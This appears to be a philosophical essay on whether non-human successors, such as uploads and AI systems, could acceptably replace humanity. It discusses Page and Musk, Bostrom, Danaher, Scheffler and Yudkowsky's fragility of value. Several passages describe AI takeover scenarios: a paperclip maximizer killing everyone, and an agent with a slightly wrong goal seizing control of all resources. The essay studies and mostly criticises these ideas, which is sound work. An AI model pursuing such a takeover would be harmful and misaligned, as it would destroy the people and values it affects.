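# Which Successors to Humanity Would Be Acceptable? The Cosmopolitan Position and Its Slippery Slope

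## The question and the distinctions it needs

Which beings could take over from present-day humanity without the future losing its worth? A successor here is any being or civilisation that comes after present humanity and shapes the future. Successors include distant generations of ordinary humans, people with altered genes, minds uploaded to computers, and machines designed from scratch. The dispute is over how much, and in what ways, they could differ from us before their taking over would count as a loss.

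The best-known instance of the dispute took place at a birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015, when Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist". We know what Page said that night through other people, whose accounts differ. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 80 people, including two guests at the party. In that account, Page predicted that humans would merge with intelligent machines, that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, and that the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would then destroy humanity. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was also there, gives a fuller version of Page's case in *Life 3.0* (2017). In his account, Page argues that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, that life can spread through the galaxy only in digital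 form, and that if people let digital minds go free, the result will almost certainly be good. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. In Tegmark's account, a "specieist" is someone who treats a life form as inferior merely because it runs on silicon rather than carbon.

Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk sets the argument in 2013. In DP Tribune's summary of it, Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence, and Musk calls human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. Musk himself gave the harshest version when he testified in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine so long as artificial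 intelligence survived. This is one man's memory of an argument more than ten years old, and he used it to explain why OpenAI exists. He told the court that the insult was the reason, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026).

Tegmark and Musk attribute different views to Page. In Tegmark's account, Page predicts that free digital minds will turn out well, while in Musk's he judges that the end of humanity wouldn't matter much provided something intelligent carried on. Someone could easily believe one and not the other. If Tegmark remembers correctly, Page's charge of specieism was also a poor answer to Musk's question. Musk had asked what the machines would do to the things people care about, and the charge concerned what the machines are made of, so the two men may well have been addressing different questions.

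### The cosmopolitan position

The defensible part of Page's side is the cosmopolitan position, which holds that beings very unlike us can have lives and ways as valuable as ours, even if we do not at first understand them. In *Cosmopolitan value*, the self-taught AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the word in its literal sense, "of the city of the cosmos", and offers two ways to understand the idea. The first generalises from history. People have often found strangers' ways repugnant or baffling and later learned that the strangers had good things of their own, and a cosmopolitan applies that lesson before meeting new strangers. The second ties worth to what we would come to value if we knew and understood more. An alien civilisation might look bizarre and empty to us at first, but once we understood it, we might find it was worth no less than ours.

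The word "can" matters in the definition. A cosmopolitan claims that a being's strangeness doesn't prove its life is worthless, which leaves open whether any particular strange being's life has value.

Political cosmopolitanism is a separate doctrine with the same name. It holds that all human beings are in some sense citizens of one world, and its adherents argue about borders, aid and global institutions. Neither view implies the other. A supporter of world government may think that only human life has value, and a nationalist may accept that a civilisation of intelligent octopuses would be as valuable as his own.

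Yudkowsky's second reading relies on the phrase *on reflection*, which is common in philosophy. What people value on reflection is what they would value if they knew more, had more time and thought more clearly. Someone who hates an unfamiliar kind of music at first may find it beautiful on reflection. People can also decide on reflection that something they first found attractive has no real value.

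Reflection is supposed to sort out terminal values above all. A terminal value is something wanted for its own sake, while an instrumental value is wanted for what it brings. Most people want money instrumentally and the company of their friends terminally. Beings with wildly different terminal values will still share many instrumental ones, because nearly anything with large ambitions needs energy, raw materials and a working knowledge of physics. We would therefore learn very little about a successor's terminal values from seeing it build power stations and do experiments.

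The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent of great power whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips. The blogger Scott Alexander used it in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) to discuss the quarrel between Page and Musk, and found that he could side with either man depending on which of two stories he imagined. In the optimistic story, machines and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember us fondly, while humans stay on Earth or die out. They have philosophical questions and political squabbles, and they make art, though it would mean as little to us as *Ulysses* would to a caveman. In the pessimistic story, a paperclip maximizer kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It is not conscious, makes no art, and does science only to improve its paperclip machinery. It erases the records of human history to use their atoms for paperclips.

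The optimistic future is *value-bearing*, meaning that it contains things that matter for their own sake, such as good experiences, relationships, understanding or art. The paperclip future is the standard example of a future that is not value-bearing. Yudkowsky considers himself a cosmopolitan but still rejects the paperclip future, because he predicts that we would be horrified by it however well we understood it. He bases this prediction on what he calls the fragility of value, the claim that losing even one of several components of what we value can remove nearly all of a future's worth.

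### Different bodies, different values

A successor can differ from us in its body or mind, and also in what it values as an end in itself. These differences are easy to confuse because, in science fiction, creatures with strange bodies usually have strange desires too.

An upload is a running copy of a particular person's mind on a computer. It has no body, and it may think a thousand times faster than the original person and hold a whole library in memory. Suppose an upload still loves the same children, hates cruelty and wants to finish the same book. Physically, it differs more from the original person than a chimpanzee does, but its terminal values are the same. Now suppose a human being, born in the usual way with an ordinary body and ordinary genes, wants nothing for its own sake except that other people be afraid. Most of us would much rather leave the future to the upload than to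 this person.

The two kinds of difference are not fully separate, because bodies shape what their owners care about. An upload that never feels hunger, for example, may in time stop caring about shared meals. Still, the two kinds call for different arguments. The charge Page made applies to people who object to silicon as such, but not to people who object to what a machine wants, since they could object to a human for the same reason.

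Values can also change without any change of body. *Value change* is any change in terminal values, within a person or between generations. For example, grandparents may care about family honour for its own sake while their grandchildren do not. If the grandchildren gave it up because of arguments their grandparents would have accepted, given time to think, then even the grandparents have some reason to respect the change. *Value drift* is value change driven by selection, circumstance or accident rather than by reasons the earlier holders would accept. Family honour might fade simply because people who cared about it had fewer children, or because a move to the city made it inconvenient. Page's forecast that many intelligences will compete and the best will win, if Metz and colleagues report it rightly, is a forecast of drift on a very large scale, since the winners of a competition for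 resources need only be good at getting resources.

### Extinction with successors and without them

The philosopher Émile Torres, writing in Salon (2023), counts at least six kinds of human extinction and describes three of them. *Terminal extinction* happens when our species dies out for ever. (The term is unrelated to terminal values.) *Final extinction* happens when our species dies out and leaves no successors. *Normative extinction* happens when there are successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity that they ought to have.

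Every final extinction is also a terminal one, but the reverse does not hold. If an asteroid killed everybody next year, the extinction would be both. If people uploaded themselves one by one over several centuries, until the last biological human died of old age, the extinction would be terminal but not final, because our species would have ended but left successors. Torres uses this contrast to accuse a group of futurist movements of warning about "human extinction" in a different sense from the one an ordinary listener understands.

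*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts an interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, and Thiel hesitated. The question was ambiguous, because it could be about whether *Homo sapiens* must last for ever or about whether everything should end. A person might hesitate over the first but not the second, so Thiel's hesitation alone does not show which he had in mind.

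The paperclip maximizer complicates the contrast between humanity ending with successors and ending without them. It would come after us and shape the future, so it is a successor in the broad sense. Its takeover would therefore not strictly be final extinction, but it would be about as complete a normative extinction as one could imagine. So having a successor is not enough, and whether one is acceptable depends almost entirely on which attributes successors ought to have. Torres's definition does not specify those attributes.

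### Steering and experiencing

Leaving animals aside, human beings have so far both decided where civilisation goes and had the experiences that make its existence good or bad, so there has been little need to distinguish the two roles. Machine successors could easily fill one role without the other.

In one possible future, people live long and happy lives on a well-run Earth while artificial systems make every large decision, including decisions that people dislike. Machines have control, but the value of that future still comes from human experience. In another, a human council governs a galaxy where most of the value comes from artificial minds, because they are nearly all of the beings who feel anything. Someone who prizes self-government will object to the first future far more than to the second. Someone who thinks that only biological beings can feel will see the second as a galaxy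 where almost no one feels anything except the few people in charge.

Views about each role range from modest to bold. A state that let an AI system nobody could bribe award public contracts, under an elected parliament, would give up very little steering. The view that human judgement should have no part in directing the world, or even people's own lives, goes much further. On experience, the modest claim is that a universe containing only artificial minds could have some worth, and the bold one is that it could have more than a human universe would. Successionism, the view that it would be good, or at least no loss, for artificial minds to take humanity's place, can be about either role, and an argument that supports it for one may not support it for the other. Musk's flicker of light is about experience, while Page's contest among intelligences is about steering, and the winner of such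 a contest might not feel anything.

### Machines as children

The hope that machines might be our offspring as well as our replacements goes back largely to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his 1988 book *Mind Children*. A review by Rasmus reproduces the passage in which Moravec promises "not oblivion" but a future he calls postbiological, and another about "our superintelligent descendants". In a passage that the online library organism.earth reprints, he writes that a world of self-improving machines would differ from the living world as much as the living world differs from the lifeless chemistry before it. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec compared the development of machines to the evolution of animals. He wrote that industrial machinery without computers had the flexibility of single-celled organisms and that the best robots of the day resembled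 simple invertebrates. He expected reptile-like competence to become possible within the decade, and robots that learn like mammals to follow over the next half century. Tegmark credits *Mind Children* with inspiring a generation of people who thought as Page did.

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, begins by complaining that our health fails before we have had time to grow wise. He proposes replacing worn body parts, then augmenting the brain, and eventually replacing it entirely using nanotechnology. He also anticipates "mind children" that think a million times faster than we do. He answers the title's question with yes, "but they will be our children".

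The word "children" covers both Moravec's robots, which are new beings that somebody builds, and Minsky's patient, an old being who changes piece by piece. It also assumes inheritance. A *descendant* is a successor that inherits something from us by birth, teaching, design or copying, and people dispute whether machines count. Human children get a great deal from their parents without anybody planning it: a nervous system of the same type, a language and years of close company. A machine might receive much of that or hardly any. A paperclip maximizer would presumably have human makers too, but few parents would recognise it as their child. Calling a machine our child expresses a hope about what it has inherited, but doesn't show that it has inherited it.

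The rest of the dispute depends on two questions. The first is which differences between us and our successors matter. One kind of answer is a *feature test*, under which acceptability depends on what the successors are like, such as whether they are conscious or capable of friendship. Another is a *process test*, under which it depends on how the change from us to them came about, such as whether the people living through it agreed to it. The second question is whether anyone can defend a line between acceptable and unacceptable successors. Parents readily accept children who differ a little from themselves, and those children will presumably do the same for their own. If we add the *tolerance premise*, that if one successor is acceptable then so is any other that differs from it only slightly, we seem committed to accepting every later generation, including eventually beings whose world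 almost everyone now alive would reject.

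## The case that descendants need not be human to be worth having

People who say that our successors need not be human may mean any of three things. The most cautious claim is that a future is not worse merely because the beings in it have unfamiliar bodies, minds or customs. A bolder claim is that some non-human futures would be better than any future open to humans as they are now. The boldest is that any intelligent successor would be good. Effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, come close to this last claim. *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes one of their websites, whose writers say they have "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure".

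These claims are more independent than they look. A person could think the end of humanity would be a real loss and still prefer a non-human future because its gains outweighed that loss. Someone else could agree that difference alone is no loss but doubt that any non-human future would be better than the best human one.

Scott Alexander accepts the cautious claim but rejects the boldest, as his two stories about machine successors show. He would call a future "basically fine" or "catastrophic" depending on which features it shared with his story about art-making cyborgs and which it shared with his story about paperclips. Ordinary humans do not inherit the galaxy in either story, so he can't be objecting merely to their absence. But the successors kill us only in the paperclip story, and a reader might be reacting only to the killing. If the paperclip maximizer did nothing until the last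 human had died of old age, I doubt many people would find the resulting future much more acceptable.

### The argument from moral progress

Yudkowsky's appeal to history can be put in three steps:

1. People have often judged strangers' lives to be worth less than their own, and they or their descendants have later seen that the judgement was false.
2. Non-human beings would be stranger to us than any human foreigner, so we are at least as likely to misjudge them.
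3. Therefore, if a non-human civilisation seems worthless to us at first, that is only weak evidence that it is worthless.

One weakness of the argument is that it draws on cases in which a hostile first impression turned out to be wrong, when some hostile impressions have held up. Human sacrifice horrified outsiders, and knowing more about it has not made it look much better. In such cases people usually came to think better of the strangers but not of the practice. A successor civilisation consists of practices as well as beings, so we might come to see that its members deserve moral concern and still think they had done something terrible with the galaxy.

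A deeper objection is that the old corrections appealed to an underlying sameness that mattered more than a visible difference. British abolitionists put the question "Am I not a man and a brother?" on their seal, pointing to a common humanity that slave-owners had ignored. Campaigners against cruelty to animals could not appeal to common humanity, so they appealed to a common capacity to suffer. Neither group asked anyone to value difference as such, which would mean valuing inanimate objects, since they differ from us far more than any foreigner does.

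If this is right, the history supports looking for the underlying sameness before condemning a strange being, but it doesn't guarantee that we will find any. If explorers found a civilisation of intelligent octopuses who mourned their dead and argued about justice, they would have good reason to distrust their initial disgust. We have no such reason with a paperclip maximizer, because by definition it lacks what we would be looking for.

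Yudkowsky observes that people who have absorbed the lesson of history often misapply it by assuming that anyone unwilling to let AI systems build whatever civilisation they like has failed to learn it. He replies that many AI alignment theorists, who study how to make such systems pursue the goals we intend, grew up on the same science fiction as these critics, with its friendly machines and the "carbon chauvinists" who mistreat them. These theorists would be content with a galaxy of non-organic beings enjoying lives we couldn't understand. He says they disagree with their critics about what a paperclip maximizer would produce, not about how widely to extend moral concern.

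The argument from moral progress therefore supports a fairly modest form of the cautious claim, that we should not trust our sense of loss about strange beings on its own. It does not support the view that a non-human future would be better than ours. People who corrected their prejudices learned that foreigners' lives were worth as much as their own, not that they were worth more.

### The argument that material makes no difference

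The charge of specieism that Larry Page made against Elon Musk depends on an argument of this kind:

1. A human life has worth because of features such as joy, understanding, love and the pursuit of worthwhile aims.
2. A feature that gives worth to one life gives the same worth to any other life that has it, whatever that life is made of.
3. A being made of silicon could have those features.
4. Therefore a silicon being's life could have as much worth as a human life.

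The second premise is hard to reject. Suppose you learned that a friend of thirty years had silicon instead of neurons in her head, and that she had enjoyed your company and grieved for her parents just as she seemed to. It would be odd to conclude that her joys had always counted for less. You might well wonder whether she had really felt them, but that doubt concerns the third premise.

Uploading makes the third premise easier to examine. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) says that uploading may be possible if we assume a computational view of the mind, on which having a mind means carrying out the right processes. If that view is correct, a good enough copy has whatever features the original had, but if it is wrong, the upload may imitate the original very well without having a mind.

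The same doubt is stronger for machines designed from scratch, because they need not copy any brain. *Should The Future Be Human?* suggests that consciousness might be a basic feature of information processing, in which case anything clever enough to outcompete us would be at least as conscious as we are. Or it might belong to only a small subset of the useful ways of processing information, and then a very capable machine could easily lack it. Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AI systems have nothing like them.

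Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, replies that we can't observe other people's experience either, so we infer it from behaviour and from analogy with our own case. If artificial beings behave as we do, he argues, the possibility that they feel nothing should trouble us no more than the same possibility for future human children. I think this makes the two cases look more alike than they are. I rely on more than behaviour when I infer that a newborn child will have feelings, because the child's brain is the same kind as mine and grew in the same way. A machine built to behave like a human would share the behaviour but not the kind of brain or development that produces it in us. I would therefore have less evidence that the machine feels anything, though this wouldn't show that it feels nothing.

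Even if every premise is true, the argument is also limited because it concerns only how good a life is for the being who lives it, and we care about other things too. If an exact duplicate replaced a child one night, the child's mother would have lost something, however well the duplicate's life went. People who dread the end of humanity may have this kind of loss in mind. They can consistently agree that silicon lives would be just as good and still mourn the human ones.

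With those qualifications, the argument supports the cautious claim for differences of material, but it doesn't cover differences in terminal values. It also doesn't favour silicon descendants over biological ones, because the second premise guarantees equal worth for equal features, and nothing in the argument implies that machines would have more of those features.

### The argument from improvement

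Bostrom offers a reason to think that some non-human lives would be better than ours:

1. Human biology gives us access to only a small part of the thoughts, feelings and activities that are possible.
2. Some of the ways of living outside that part are far better than any within it.
3. Beings who lived in those ways would be very different from us, and much of their world would look alien to us.
4. Therefore some of the best futures are non-human.

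Bostrom supports the first premise by comparing us with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee lacks the mental capacity to understand human ambitions, philosophies or friendships, and he sees no reason to think that our biology is free of such limits. We can't picture a sphere in 200 dimensions, or read every book in the Library of Congress and remember them all. He suggests that we may be just as unable to grasp the concerns of a radically enhanced being.

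Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a *posthuman* as a being with at least one general capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. The capacities he considers are staying healthy and active, thinking, and feeling. He argues that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people now alive. He doesn't defend every posthuman way of living, because some would be wretched, as some human lives are. He also sets aside whether the change is feasible, what it would cost and what it would do to society, so even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't settle whether we should attempt the change.

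The case is persuasive mostly because of a story about you. At first your knee stops hurting, you concentrate better, and you play the saxophone in a jazz band instead of watching four hours of television a day. Later you celebrate your 170th birthday. You speak a language that grew out of English and can express thoughts no unenhanced human could have, and you listen to music that is as much better than Mozart as Mozart is than bad Muzak. You still feel for people who suffer misfortune, and you belong to an organisation that tries to reduce the suffering of wild animals.

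The story is attractive partly because its hero keeps many of the values that readers hold. Bostrom's posthuman is kind, sociable and fond of music, so readers can approve of the later stages by their own standards. A life whose pleasures had no human counterpart would be harder to find attractive, although the chimpanzee comparison suggests that some of the best lives may be like that.

Bostrom also thinks many people already want more than they say they do. In one survey he cites, 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. When asked later in the same survey whether living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress, 64% said yes. This is good evidence that people's first answers about long life are unreliable, but much weaker evidence that they want to be posthuman, since some people already live to 100.

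The number of unexplored ways of living is not enough to support the second premise. If we know only a small part of the possible ways of living, the rest presumably includes worse lives than ours as well as better ones. Bostrom needs only some of them to be better, which is plausible, but somebody still has to find the good ones and steer towards them. If we are to posthumans as chimpanzees are to us, it is fair to ask how we could tell which ones are good.

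Bostrom answers with David Lewis's theory of value, which holds that something is a value for you if you would want to want it if you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Some posthuman goods may already be among our values in this sense, even though we lack the senses or intelligence to be acquainted with them and don't yet understand them. A future could therefore look alien to us and still be better by our own standards. But this argument relies on ranking futures by the standards we would hold on reflection, so anyone who uses it to say that some successors would be better than humans also accepts that others could be worse.

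It is also unclear whether the beings who enjoyed these goods would be us. Bostrom points out that people already survive large changes, such as an education or an unexpected cure, and he thinks that adding capacities threatens a person's identity less than removing them. He concedes that a radically different being might not be the same person as the human it came from, but says we might still favour posthumans over humans in the future if posthuman lives would be more worthwhile. This moves from a reason for me to improve my own life to a reason to prefer that other beings exist, and someone who accepts the first might reject the second.

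Many people hope that humans will merge with AI and so share in whatever comes next. *Should The Future Be Human?* argues that this will not happen by default, citing chess as a precedent. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. If the same happened in other fields, an alien and wonderful future might include no one we know. Chess is a narrow precedent, though, because people might merge with machines to enjoy and understand more, even if merging gave them no competitive advantage.

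### The argument from continuity of purpose

A different case for non-human heirs begins with our own lives. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, uses "afterlife" to mean that other people will go on living after we die. He asks each of us to imagine living a normal lifespan but knowing that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after our death. He thinks few of us would be indifferent just because we wouldn't be there to see it, and that much of what we now do would seem less worth doing. A scientist may happily work on a cancer cure that won't arrive in her lifetime, but she would have little reason to continue if nobody would be alive to receive it.

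Part of our dismay would be for the people we love, who would die early. To remove that part, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and no one has recorded a birth for more than twenty-five years, but nobody has to die young. He finds it plausible that people would still sink into apathy and despair, and would lose confidence in the value of many activities, perhaps including reading novels or eating a good meal. He expects that relief from severe pain, and probably friendship, would continue to matter. But he concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival does.

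Danaher builds an argument for artificial successors on this foundation. Slightly shortened, it goes:

1. The lives of those who exist after us are an important source of meaning in our own.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that make it more likely that such lives will continue.
3. Creating artificial offspring is more likely to achieve this than having biological children.
4. Therefore we have reason to create artificial offspring.

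He uses *artificial offspring* to mean beings we construct that resemble us in how they think and what they care about, with the android Data from *Star Trek* as his model. He holds that nothing in the infertility scenario makes species membership important in itself. We would despair because nobody would be left to share our concerns and continue our science, art and traditions. Beings with different genes, or none, could do all of that. They might also do it for longer, because they would need no oxygen or water, would be less vulnerable to radiation and could live long enough to travel between the stars.

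The durability of artificial heirs helps address an objection to Scheffler that Danaher takes from Mark Johnston. If each generation's life has meaning only because a later generation will live meaningfully, then life looks like a Ponzi scheme, in which every investor depends on the next and the last ones lose everything. Danaher thinks the objection may be mistaken, but that it would be wise to hedge against it by having heirs who could last indefinitely. But longer-lived heirs would only delay the collapse unless the universe allows life to go on forever. Danaher replies that he needs to show only that artificial heirs would do better than biological ones.

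In a long footnote, Scheffler himself imagines that humans are about to disappear and that a new species of non-human persons will suddenly emerge. He allows that they might provide some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubts that their survival would seem to us "just as good as the survival of our own". This is partly because he thinks we want what he calls a personalized relation to the future. We want to think of the future as a party we had to leave early, where we would still know people and feel at home, and he suspects that the new species couldn't give us that.

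This doubt applies less to Danaher's artificial offspring than to Scheffler's imagined species, because the offspring could grow up among us, learn our languages and remember us by name, while Scheffler's species appears from nowhere. But Scheffler also says that the survival of human beings matters to us even though their values will change in ways we can't foresee and wouldn't always welcome. If he is right, we want something from our heirs besides shared values, and Danaher has left it out.

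Danaher tries to settle the matter by repeating the doomsday thought experiment with artificial beings. Suppose that the next generation consists entirely of androids like Data, and that a catastrophe will wipe them out thirty days after you die. He reports a similar dismay, and infers that we can be equally invested in an artificial future. I don't think the experiment shows that much, because the androids are the only heirs we have in it, and their destruction would be dreadful even if they were a poor substitute for human descendants. A better test would be to put the androids into the infertile world, safe and ready to carry on, and ask whether the humans there would recover their interest in cancer research, music and food. I suspect many would recover some of it and few would recover all of it, but nobody can do more than guess. Scheffler calls these very hard empirical questions.

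Philosophers disagree about how much the conclusion depends on Scheffler's wider philosophy. Cholbi argues that people with many different outlooks have reason to hope for a collective afterlife, and that they probably don't need to share Scheffler's view of value to do so. If Cholbi is right, Danaher's first premise has broader support than Scheffler gave it, though this would not settle whether the hope is for humans.

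If Danaher's argument succeeds, it supports more than the cautious claim, because it shows that some non-human futures would be better in one respect, as safer places for the things we care about. The support is unusual because, as Danaher says, his argument depends on what artificial offspring would do for the meaning of *our* lives, not on how good their own lives would be. He also claims only that we have a reason to create them, which other reasons might outweigh, and he is happy for people to keep having children in the usual way.

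In a note, he adds that it is very important that his heirs not differ drastically from us, and that their abilities lie within the normal human range or slightly beyond it, because otherwise they might stop caring about our projects. This is in tension with the argument from improvement. Bostrom's 170-year-old is attractive because she has left so much of ordinary life behind, and a being who had gone much further might care as little about finishing our symphonies as we do about finishing a chimpanzee's termite hunt. People who want the best possible lives and people who want faithful heirs may both welcome non-human successors, yet disagree about nearly every particular one.

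### Intelligence on its own

None of these arguments shows that every intelligent successor would be good. In each, a successor's worth depends on something besides intelligence, such as joy, shared purposes or goods that we would want on reflection. To conclude that intelligence is enough, a defender would have to add that any sufficiently intelligent being will have these things too.

*Should The Future Be Human?* gives reasons to doubt that AI successors would have art, music or a society of individuals. Almost any goal requires some physics, but art and music may come largely from the human drive to show off to one another, and music may also be a by-product of other features of the human brain. A machine ruthlessly optimised for one task might have neither art nor music. Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AI systems as successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals,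 but he suspects that many copies of one system working together could be closer to a hive mind than to a nation.

A defender might reply that intelligence is valuable in itself, whatever it accompanies. Then the paperclip future would count as a great success, since it involves an enormous amount of clever engineering. I can't refute someone who accepts that result, but the lesson about despised foreigners doesn't support it, and neither does the point that it doesn't matter whether a mind is made of silicon.

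Alexander also describes successors he would resist even though they have everything one could ask for. In his example, scientists detect an alien fleet heading for Earth and learn from intercepted messages that the aliens plan to kill all humans and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. Alexander asks whether we should stop them if we could do it with a microbe or a computer virus. He bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans, and he thinks calling this speciesist would be as strange as calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He argues that if the aliens want to kill us, they are not as superior as they think, and he appeals to basic rights to life, liberty and property.

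That last remark is weaker than the appeal to rights. Human conquerors have done monstrous things and later produced fine poetry, and the aliens might do the same. Their civilisation could then be well worth having in the universe, even though we would have been right to fight them off.

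## Why the position does not accept every successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that beings utterly unlike us could have wonderful lives, but that most possible minds would make a future with almost nothing worthwhile in it. These beliefs don't conflict, because the first concerns which futures have worth and the second concerns how often such futures come about. Similarly, someone can believe that a great many dishes would taste good and that a random mixture of chemicals almost certainly wouldn't.

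In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky says that if things go right, the future will hold a galaxy of strange and flourishing beings. But he expects this only if the goals that shape the future inherit a great deal, reliably and in detail, from human morals and from what he calls *metamorals*, roughly the standards by which people revise their morals. Without that inheritance, he predicts a future so dull that we wouldn't mourn its loss.

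Yudkowsky argues that even an alien paradise depends on human morals, because the wish for a strange and marvellous future is itself a human wish. People give up an old rule because of some higher standard they also hold, as when a love of fairness leads someone to drop a prejudice. A paperclip maximizer has no higher standard that counts against paperclips, so it could fully understand our reasons for preferring a varied universe and still have no motive to create one.

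*On seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures* poses a puzzle about two futures. In one, alien AI systems promptly replace everybody. In the other, humanity spends a million years growing into galaxy-sized beings. The puzzle is why we should prefer the second when both would look incomprehensible to us. On Yudkowsky's view, the second future has a history that the first lacks, in which beings who cared about some of what we care about chose each stage of their growth because they saw something good in it.

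Taken literally, though, Yudkowsky's demand for inheritance is too strong. He doesn't think aliens on a distant planet must be worthless, even though they would inherit nothing from human morals. In *In Praise of Boredom* he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three things whose loss would harm the future most. He adds that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved just a few such things. So a successor should be judged by its values, and inheriting them from us is only the most dependable way he knows for it to get the right ones.

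### Three futures with one thing missing

*Value is Fragile* makes its case with minds that have nearly all of human value and lack one part.

Yudkowsky imagines a mind that lacks boredom, our desire not to do the same thing over and over. It works out the best possible experience and replays it forever. A second mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a great discovery, met the perfect lover or helped a friend, but none of this has happened. A third mind values everything we do except experience itself. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this third mind is possible.

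Yudkowsky uses cases like these to argue that value is fragile, but he doesn't say that every loss is fatal. For example, a civilisation that had lost its taste for vanilla ice cream would be fine.

The three cases are not equally convincing. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a decent number of people, including some of his friends, would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or pleasant illusions. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good should regard the mind that replays its best experience as a triumph. Far fewer people would defend the universe without consciousness, though Carlsmith knows some who are less troubled by it than Yudkowsky is. It is much easier to show that the first two futures are worse than they could have been than to show that they are worth nothing.

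One reader of the essay challenged the boredom case differently, arguing that competition would keep minds without boredom from taking over. Spiders and sea urchins seem to tolerate monotony, while parrots, dogs and humans suffer from it. The animals that suffer tend to live long, have large brains and face changing surroundings, so they need to learn. The reader argued that if future minds had to keep adapting to one another, they would need boredom too, and we would no longer need to fear paperclip maximizers.

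Yudkowsky's essay suggests a reply. An agent that values novelty only as a means to a goal has a reason to explore until it has probably found the best method, after which it should keep using that method. Humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake and get bored even with things that work. Ongoing competition might sustain the instrumental kind of curiosity, but it wouldn't obviously produce a mind that kept listening to new music after winning.

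### Adding the parts or multiplying them

Whether value is fragile depends partly on how its parts combine. Suppose a future's worth has ten components, such as consciousness, friendship, novelty and understanding, and each gets a score from 0 (wholly absent) to 1 (as good as it could be). The future's overall score could be the average of the ten scores or their product.

| Scores of the ten components | Average | Product |
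|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.99 | 0.99 | about 0.90 |
| All ten at 0.9 | 0.9 | about 0.35 |
| One at 0.5, nine at 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| One at 0, nine at 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

If worth is the average of ten components, a future that is nine-tenths right on every component has nine-tenths of the possible worth, and so does a future that is perfect except for one missing component. If worth is the product, the first future has only about a third of the possible worth (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35) and the second has none. The product therefore makes value fragile both to many modest shortfalls and to the complete absence of one component. All three of Yudkowsky's cases involve a complete absence.

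The average is the right model if the components are good independently of one another. If a town with a fine orchestra and good friendships lost the orchestra, it would be worse off, but the friendships would be worth as much as before. The product is the right model if each component is necessary for the others to have any worth. Consciousness seems necessary in this way, because it is hard to see what would be good about a friendship that neither friend experienced. We can decide between the models for a given component by imagining it removed and asking whether the remaining goods still seem good.

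The answer will probably differ between components, in which case neither model is right for all ten. We might, for example, multiply the average of the other nine by consciousness. Losing art would then leave eight-ninths of the possible worth, while losing consciousness would leave none. A mixed model like this fits Yudkowsky's statement that only some losses are fatal, but the argument then depends on which ones are, and people disagree about whether losing boredom or contact with reality would be fatal.

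The product also can't represent futures that are worse than nothing. If we gave suffering a negative score, two kinds of suffering would absurdly multiply to a positive number. A universe full of paperclips and one full of torture both lack what we want, but only the second contains something we desperately want to avoid. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might be fairly content with the paperclips.

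### How a small error in a goal becomes a large loss

Yudkowsky also thinks that small mistakes in a powerful mind's goal would lead to large losses, even if no component were missing entirely. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he imagines an exact, 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and claims that if we start to mutate it, the value that an AI pursuing it would create "falls off rapidly".

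Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning by supposing that an agent's goal is nearly the same as ours. Among ordinary options, the ones that score well by its standard tend to score well by ours too, so we may hardly notice a difference while it chooses among them. A much more powerful agent searches a far larger range of possibilities, most of them unlike anything we have met, and over that range the two standards may stop agreeing. If they do, an option's having the highest possible score by the agent's standard is no evidence of how it scores by ours. We should then expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which would be worth little to us. Writers on AI call this *extremal Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it.

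A toy example shows where the argument is strong. A civilisation divides its resources among our ten components, and the worth of the result is the product of the ten shares, so an equal division is best. An agent then takes over that cares about nine of the components just as we do but doesn't care about the tenth. If it had little power and merely chose which of several existing towns to live in, the town it chose would probably have the tenth component too. With full control of the resources, it would put nothing into the tenth, because by its standard anything spent there is waste, and the result would be worth nothing.

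Other errors do less damage. Suppose the agent does care about the tenth component, but only enough to give it half as much as each of the others. The outcome is then worth about 84% as much as the best possible one, which is a real loss but still far better than a world of paperclips.

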